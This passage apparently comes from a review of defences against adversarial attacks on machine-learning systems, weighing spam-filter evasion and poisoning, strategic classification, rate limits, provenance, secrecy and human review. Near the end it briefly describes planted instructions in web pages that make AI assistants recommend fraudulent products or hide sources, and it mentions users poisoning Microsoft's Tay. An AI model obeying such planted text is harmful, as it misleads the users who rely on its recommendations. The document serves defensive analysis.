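An owner can avoid having to predict the attacker's changes by relying on features that the attacker cannot change without losing money. Researchers call these conserved features. A phisher can leave out the logo but not the form that collects the password. A spammer can disguise the word "refinance" but needs a way for buyers to respond, such as a link or a phone number.

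Accounting already works partly in this way. Reducing a cost in one place increases an entry somewhere else, and several ratios in the M-score compare one year with the next, so a trick that helps this year can hurt the following year. Raff and colleagues note that their best success rate, 66%, is low compared with attacks on image classifiers. They think this is mainly because fraud scores use only a few ratios, which leaves an attacker less to manipulate. The comparison is loose, since an attack on an image classifier can succeed without also raising earnings.

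Liu and colleagues suggest that AI search services give less weight to very recent posts and look for accounts that suddenly change subject or publish near-identical articles on several sites. They have not tested these ideas. An account's history is harder to fake than an article, but the firm they paid $14 already had accounts with a history of posts on unrelated commercial subjects, so a service that checked only an account's age would have missed them.

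Adding a second model can also make evasion harder, because the attacker has to satisfy both. Raff and colleagues tested this with another published fraud score, the S-score. With changes of up to 20%, the attack succeeded in 66% of cases when only earnings and the M-score counted. The success rate fell to 37% when the altered accounts also had to improve the S-score but the attack program had not considered it. When the program considered all three, the rate rose to 62%. Nearly all of the protection therefore came from the attacker not knowing about the S-score, whose formula is as public as the M-score's.

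## What traditional techniques stop and what they leave open

Companies were testing models, retraining them and checking users' accounts before anyone studied attacks on learning systems. In the claim that such traditional techniques are necessary but not sufficient, "necessary" means that an attack succeeds and earns more than it costs once the owner removes the technique from an otherwise unchanged system. "Not sufficient" means that some attack succeeds while the technique is in place. For a spammer, whether an attack earns more than it costs depends on the break-even pass rate.

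Nearly every technique is insufficient on its own, so the claim that traditional techniques are insufficient matters only if a profitable attack can get past all of them together.

### Testing on data set aside

A developer who sets some labelled messages aside for testing uses each message only once, either to train or to test. Cross-validation uses every message for both. The developer splits the messages into, say, ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. Testing is necessary because a company that used neither method might deploy a filter that misses half of all ordinary spam, and spammers would get through without changing their messages.

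Cross-validation can accurately measure a filter's error rate on existing mail, but that rate may not hold once spammers change their messages. Dalvi and colleagues showed this with a naive Bayes filter, which they tested by ten-part cross-validation on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages and blocked 2 legitimate ones, an error rate of about 3%. When they let a simulated spammer add up to 20 words to each spam message, the filter missed all 481.

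Testing works better against some poisoning attacks. Any test on legitimate messages would reveal the damage from the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. An attack that targets one future message, such as a rival's offer, leaves the test score almost unchanged.

### Giving old data new weights

If an owner knows how new mail differs from old mail, training can correct for the difference. The learning algorithm minimises

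Σ w(x) ℓ(y, f(x)), with w(x) = P_E(x) / P_T(x)

where P_T(x) is how common a message x is in the training data and P_E(x) how common it is in deployment. If messages about Christmas make up 1% of the training data and 5% of December's mail, each old one counts five times.

The method requires that every kind of message in the new mail also occur in the training data, and that a message with given content be as likely to be spam as it was before. Christmas mail meets the second requirement reasonably well, since an advertisement for Christmas gifts was spam last year too.

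Reweighting fails when spammers respond to the filter. Suppose that only one of the company's 1,000 training messages contains both "refinance" and "meeting", and that it is a legitimate message from a bank's adviser. Spammers discover that the combination works, and soon 20% of incoming mail contains both words. The combination is now 200 times as common, so reweighting counts the adviser's message 200 times, still labelled legitimate. If nothing else about the mail changes, the score of the altered advertisement falls from 0.9 to about −4.8. Even the unaltered advertisement now scores −0.9, and the filter lets it in. Reweighting has made the attack more effective because the spammers chose a combination that appears only in legitimate mail in the training data.

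A simpler correction adjusts only for the share of spam, which can swing widely within a month. If spam rises from half of the mail to 90%, the first term of the naive Bayes score rises from zero to 2.2. The advertisement with "meeting" then scores 3.1 instead of 0.9, and the filter blocks it, along with the adviser's next honest message. But if the spammer also adds "agenda", a word as typical of legitimate mail as "meeting", the score falls to 0.1. The correction barely passes the test of necessity because the spammer needs only one extra word to get around it.

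### Retraining and its side door

Retraining is more plausibly necessary, because without it attackers can reuse a successful trick indefinitely. The sooner the owner retrains, the fewer campaigns can profit from the same trick.

Frequent retraining is expensive because people have to label new messages. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) proposes a group of models that detects when its accuracy may be falling and retrains itself without human help. On spam from blogs, this significantly reduced how often the classifiers had to be retrained.

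Automatic retraining can also turn evasion into poisoning. Suppose the company's filter labels its own training data and nobody corrects the labels. A spammer sends nine refinancing advertisements with "meeting" added. The filter accepts them, labels them as legitimate and retrains on them. They have the same effect as the nine planted messages in the earlier example, and the filter then accepts the rest of the campaign without the added word.

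Human labelling prevents this attack, since staff would label the nine advertisements as spam, but it does not prevent the dictionary attack, in which correct labels cause the damage.

### A contest that never settles

Retraining is one side's move in a contest, and the other side moves next. Dalvi and colleagues modelled three moves.

1. The owner trains a naive Bayes filter on data that no attacker has touched.
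2. The spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that would get each blocked message accepted, and makes them if they cost less than acceptance is worth.
3. The owner works out how the spammer chooses changes, and builds a new filter that allows for them.

Each side knows the other's costs and gains, and the spammer knows the first filter completely, but the spammer assumes the owner is unaware of the attack.

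In the third move, the owner estimates how likely each message is among spam that the spammer has already altered:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that the spammer would turn into x′

In the running example, 20% of spam contains "refinance", and the spammer would add "meeting" to essentially all of those messages, so about 20% of spam should now contain both words. If the two words occur independently in legitimate mail, only 0.08% of it contains both. The odds that a message with both words is spam are 250 to 1, compared with 2.5 to 1 under the old filter, so the new filter blocks it. By the same formula, the new filter accepts the advertisement without "meeting", because a spammer who follows the plan would never send it.

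The results on the linguistics list were as follows, with a false positive counted as ten times as harmful as a false negative.

| What the spammer could do to each message | Spam missed by naive Bayes, out of 481 | Spam missed by the new filter |
|---|---|---|
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer added words to messages, the new filter did about as well as naive Bayes had done with no attack, and it blocked no legitimate mail. But Dalvi and colleagues had given the filter the spammer's exact costs and method. They concede that real opponents are unlikely to know these things about each other, though they think each could make a rough guess.

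They then let the contest continue for several rounds. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes copy of the current filter on its decisions and attacked the copy, and then the filter's owner responded. The filter that took the attack into account beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but its performance kept alternating between two levels. When spammers used a harmless word heavily, it became a sign of spam, so they dropped it. The word then became a sign of legitimate mail again, and they went back to it.

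This cycle also makes it hard to choose between filters by testing them on last month's mail. A filter that blocks advertisements containing "meeting" may look better on that mail, but spammers would have switched to "agenda" if it had been running. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) offers a fairer measure, Stackelberg regret, which compares a learner's average loss with that of the best fixed classifier in hindsight, allowing for the different behaviour that classifier would have provoked.

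### Publishing the rule first

An owner can also choose a rule that will still work after people respond to it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury has labelled examples and knows what changes cost the Contestant. It moves first by publishing a classifier. The Contestant sees the classifier and changes an input if being accepted is worth more than the change costs. The Jury wants its decisions to match the true labels of the original inputs.

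Suppose a review site's data show that reviewers with 50 or more followers are usually honest, and that every reviewer would buy up to 40 extra followers to get a review accepted. If the site publishes a cut-off of 50, a spammer with 10 followers buys 40 and gets in. If it publishes a cut-off of 90, only reviewers who started with at least 50 will reach it. The site then classifies reviewers as accurately as it would if nobody bought followers, but an honest reviewer with 50 followers now has to buy 40 more.

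The remedy works because followers cost money. Requiring more harmless words for a message to pass the filter would do little to stop spam, because a spammer can add words like "meeting" almost for free.

Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can come as close as desired to the best possible accuracy when costs are "separable", which means that they have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

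Here x is the original input, y is the altered one, and the two functions assign a value to each. The cost of extra followers fits this form. For costs in general, getting close to the best accuracy is NP-hard, even if the Jury knows the correct label of every possible input. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats this game as a case of a wider problem in which predictions change the data they are meant to predict.

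Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site where users recommend places. They assumed that a spammer loses money by removing a link or a phone number but can add words cheaply. Simulated spammers then responded to each classifier. The new method beat a standard support vector machine once the spammers changed their reviews even slightly, including when their true costs differed from the assumed ones. Hardt and colleagues describe the exact costs they chose as rather arbitrary.

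Vorobeychik points out that nearly all versions of this problem are mathematically identical to evasion, except in how researchers choose the cost function. Yet the two fields have borrowed little from each other. This method and the filter that Dalvi and colleagues built are both attack-aware defences, and they outperform ordinary classifiers, which is good evidence that standard training leaves something out.

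### Accounts and rate limits

Conventional security controls work on a different part of the problem. They restrict who can reach the model, how often, and with what data.

A rate limit slows the search for a spam filter's weaknesses. Lowd and Meek's most thorough search for good words took about 62,000 test messages against a naive Bayes filter. If each account can send 100 messages a day, a spammer with one account needs 620 days. Without a limit, a script might finish in an afternoon. But a rate limit does nothing against a spammer who picks good words from public text, since that attack needs no test messages.

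With 620 accounts, the spammer could finish the thorough search in a day, so a rate limit works only if checks on new accounts keep the spammer from opening that many. These checks also protect the training data, since false "not spam" reports and fake customer profiles require accounts too.

An account check can itself depend on a model that someone can fool. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, describe a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to approve invoices. Criminals animated stolen photographs of other people with deepfake software to pass the check, and obtained $77 million. It is rare to know how much attackers gained by fooling a model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris recommend that such offices register people in person and give each a cryptographic key for signing invoices. Removing face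 recognition from the decision in this way is a better solution than making it harder to fool.

### Where the data came from

Raff, Benaroch and Farris also propose that whoever labels a training example should digitally sign the example and its label together. If anyone later changes either one, the signature no longer matches, and the owner can return to an earlier, clean copy. Vassilev and colleagues similarly suggest combining data cleaning with cryptographic proof of the data's origin and integrity.

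Without such checks, an intruder could switch a few labels in a database and nobody might notice. The checks force the attacker to influence the example before anyone labels it, get a job as a labeller, or do both. Having several people label each example makes it harder to attack as a labeller.

Anyone who can send an email can use the first route. If the emails in the attack on SpamBayes had been signed, every signature would have been valid. Provenance shows who supplied a message and whether it has changed since, but a message can be authentic and still be written to mislead the filter.

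### Keeping the model secret

Secrecy helps to some extent. Raff, Benaroch and Farris cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything. But an attacker can make money at 33%. In the invented refinancing campaign, that success rate would bring in $1,650 against costs of $1,000.

Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because of leaks and because of query attacks like those of Lowd and Meek. Companies that install their model on customers' computers have even less chance of keeping it secret. The antivirus product Cylance combined a learned detector with a list of features of trusted programs. Outsiders extracted the list from the product and used it for a good-word attack. They copied strings from it into malicious files, and the detector passed them.

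Secrecy also affects honest people. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies a version of the Jury's game in which the Contestant has to estimate an unpublished classifier from examples. On the review site, an honest reviewer with 60 followers who does not know that the cut-off is 90 might buy 20 more and still be rejected. A professional spammer with many accounts, however, would have more examples to learn from.

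### What human reviewers can catch

People can notice that a page asking for a "Passwrd" is odd, even if a model fails to flag it. Raff, Benaroch and Farris recommend that owners check a random sample of a model's decisions whether or not they expect attacks, because the results give an upper limit on how common attacks are likely to be. If a company checks 300 random decisions and finds no attack, it can be about 95% confident that attacks affect fewer than 1% of its decisions.

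That is reassuring about spam but much less so about the bidder. If the rival's blocked offer is one of 10,000 messages, a random check of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. It would be sensible to have people check every blocked message from a known supplier, but the company would only know to do this if somebody had already thought of this attack.

Human review can also protect training. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users as they talked to it, and they soon got it to write racist messages. Raff, Benaroch and Farris think that having a person review the incoming data and each update before release would have greatly reduced the risk, at a small cost compared with the damage to Microsoft's reputation.

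### How Facebook's layers support each other

Facebook combines many of these controls in the four layers described earlier, which examine automation, access, activity and content. Apruzzese and colleagues say that the first three are mostly well-known security practices, some of which may not need machine learning. The models that judge content are the last layer of defence.

The layers also share information. If the access layer flags an account as suspicious but the evidence is too weak to justify blocking it, the activity layer can lower that account's rate limit. The account's owner can still post, but can test fewer variations.

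As an invented example, suppose each of four layers lets through a quarter of spam posts. If their errors were independent, one post in 256 would pass all four. However, the errors are related, because somebody who posts by hand, from a genuine account, at a normal pace, passes the first three layers. Only the content model can stop this person's spam, and it lets through one post in four.

Apruzzese and colleagues expect most of the violations that reach the last layer to be small and to come from real users. The earlier layers are effective against a spammer who needs millions of views, because the spammer cannot get them one careful post at a time. They help much less against an attacker who needs only a few successes.

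### Attacks that break no rules

Suppose a spammer uses a real account to send a modest number of messages padded with words from news reports. The spammer passes every account check and stays under every rate limit, without touching the training data or using any secret information. No reviewer sees the messages unless the filter or a recipient flags them. If the filter misclassifies the messages, nothing else in the system is designed to correct the error.

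Controls that look for forbidden actions will miss attacks that use only permitted ones, such as sending an email, filing accounts or publishing a web page. *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (2018) gives an example from payment fraud. Fraudsters might learn that a very large transaction attracts attention and make many small ones instead. Each small payment looks like those that honest customers routinely make.

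AI assistants have the same difficulty with the pages they read. Vassilev and colleagues warn that planted instructions can make an assistant recommend fraudulent products or hide sources, and that no current defence fully prevents this. They suggest designing systems on the assumption that some attacks will work, and limiting the consequences, for example by using several models with different permissions. This ordinary security practice can stop a planted instruction from causing a payment or revealing a customer's files. It does not help if the attacker only wants a recommendation, because the assistant must have permission to recommend products.

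This is the profitable attack that can get past all the traditional techniques together. Its profits vary. Account checks and rate limits restrict its scale, which may be enough to make spamming unprofitable, but the bidder needs only one success and a seller needs only a few well-placed pages.

### The case for managing without robust models

Raff, Benaroch and Farris accept that such attacks are possible but argue that most companies should not respond by building a robust model, meaning one that attackers cannot easily fool. Their argument is about cost. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs. If all errors are equally costly, the two models do equally well when

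z = A × p

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%, or no more than 0.95 percentage points lower. Robust models are usually less accurate than ordinary ones, and training one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing, so a company that is rarely attacked may well lose money by using one.

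The result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same. If a successful attack costs *k* times as much as an ordinary error, the same reasoning gives

z = A × p × k / (1 − p + p × k)

With *k* = 10, the robust model needs only 86.3% accuracy. Raff, Benaroch and Farris recognise that the difference can be even larger. An honest borrower who receives a loan by mistake may return the money, while a fraudster may already have moved it to a country that won't help recover it.

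They also rate how realistic each type of attack is for an average company. They consider poisoning unrealistic or impractical, and think owners can mostly deal with model theft by other means. They rate evasion, which anyone who can send an email can try, as realistic unless it requires complete knowledge of the model.

To support the ratings, Raff, Benaroch and Farris examined eight published cases and found that other controls could have dealt with most of them. In one, researchers copied a translation service for a single pair of languages. The service covered more than 100 languages, so copying all of it would have required repeating the work over 5,000 times, and a thief might as well build a new service. In another, researchers copied the spam filter of the security company Proofpoint, using data that the product added to emails, and then used the copy to evade the original. Raff,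 Benaroch and Farris consider the risk low because other parts of the detection system still worked. They found robust models most useful when thieves had already stolen data, or when customers could take the product apart, as with Cylance.

These cases are a poor guide to how often people attack models for money. Raff, Benaroch and Farris chose them from a public catalogue and left out attacks carried out by hand, such as the one on Tay. That rule would also exclude many of the blurred logos and misspelt login forms that phishers used in 2022. The low rating for poisoning is hard to reconcile with the large campaigns of false reports that Google saw at Gmail.

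The paper also makes exceptions for many of the owners that profit-seeking attackers care about most. It recommends attention to robust models for governments, banks and other financial institutions, companies that supply models to others, and anyone whose system offers attackers a high reward. The tax office, the fraud detector, the commercial spam filter and the AI assistant each fall into at least one of these groups. Raff, Benaroch and Farris also expect that if a company improves only its standard security, attacks on its model will eventually become the easiest way in, and they want every company to include robustness in its long-term plans.

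The claim about "most applications" may be right, because most models classify data that nobody gains by falsifying. A factory that predicts when its machines will need repair has little reason to buy a robust model. The argument is much weaker for a system that can block a stranger from making a sale, because the stranger gains by fooling it.

The paper also goes beyond traditional techniques by advising owners to list plausible attacks on each model and add rules that are hard to get round. These steps defend against somebody who targets the model, even if the model stays the same. The dispute is more about where to put the defence than about whether to have one.

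### No proofs on either side

Robust models come without a guarantee, so an owner cannot compare their price with a known benefit. Vassilev and colleagues note that designers can formally prove many cryptographic methods secure under stated conditions, but widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. Developers adopt defences because they seem to work, and Vassilev and colleagues call designing them "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process". In theory, detecting that an input is an attack is as hard as classifying it correctly despite the attack. Mathematically verifying a model could provide guarantees, but it is very expensive, and other industries mainly use it where regulators require it.

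Defences often fail once attackers adapt to them, and this applies to robust models as well as conventional controls. That is a reason to use both where the stakes justify the cost, because an attacker then has to defeat defences that fail in different ways.

### What practitioners do

The people who run these systems have mostly treated attacks on models as a low priority. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations and found that most lacked the tools to protect their models, detect attacks or respond to them. Only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models, according to Raff, Benaroch and Farris.

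Apruzzese and colleagues summarise four further studies from 2021 and 2022. In the first, many developers admitted that they had never thought about securing their models. The second found that 41% of mobile apps with machine learning did nothing to protect the model. The third concluded that most developers did not understand the subject well enough to secure a working system, although one in three of them felt insecure about it. In the fourth, hundreds of practitioners gave their opinion on countermeasures, and the general reaction was "Why do so?"

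More recent evidence is limited. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. People with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. Ten of the twelve had worked in machine learning, so there were only two people to compare them with. The result is plausible, but the survey is far too small to establish it.

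In a much larger survey, the SANS Institute (2026), which trains security staff, asked 536 professionals about a related subject, the use of AI in security work. According to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* (2026), 78% were actively using AI in their security strategy, up from half a year earlier. But 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, including false alarms, difficulty with new threats, and confident answers that were wrong. The survey did not cover whether attackers had caused these errors. The errors still matter for human review, because a reviewer who relies on an AI summary may repeat the mistake the review was meant to catch.

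Practitioners may give attacks on models low priority because such attacks are rare or because nobody is looking for them, so low priority is not evidence of low risk. A company that had not noticed its filter hiding a rival's offer would answer a survey the same way as a company that had never been attacked. The surveys do show that many owners have yet to make the risk assessment that Raff, Benaroch and Farris consider the first step.

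### Both tests applied to each technique

The table applies the two tests to the techniques above and to regularisation, robust estimators and outlier removal, which are also part of general machine learning practice.

| Technique | Attacks it stops or makes expensive | Attacks it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out testing and cross-validation | Ordinary spam sent to an unchecked filter; poisoning that visibly lowers accuracy | Inputs chosen because the model errs on them; poisoning aimed at one future message |
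| Reweighting | Few; correcting for a higher share of spam may cost a spammer an extra word | Any change that responds to the model |
| Periodic retraining | Repeated use of an old trick | New tricks; messages planted in the next training set |
| Regularisation and robust estimators | A few extreme records; evasion that relies on one or two very strong words | Fake records that look ordinary; long padding |
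| Outlier removal | Poison that looks unusual, such as a whole dictionary in one message | Poison placed just inside the limits |
| Account checks | False reports and ratings from large numbers of new accounts | Established accounts; companies that publish under their own names |
| Rate limits | Searches that need thousands of test messages | Attacks that need few tests or none |
| Data provenance | Changes to examples or labels after labelling | Misleading messages that arrive in the normal way |
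| Secrecy about the model | Exact calculation of the cheapest change | Guesses from public text; copies of the model; leaks |
| Human review | Obvious or frequently repeated manipulation | A single error among thousands; errors that no one flags |
| Limited permissions for AI assistants | Planted instructions to make payments or reveal files | Recommendations based on planted pages |
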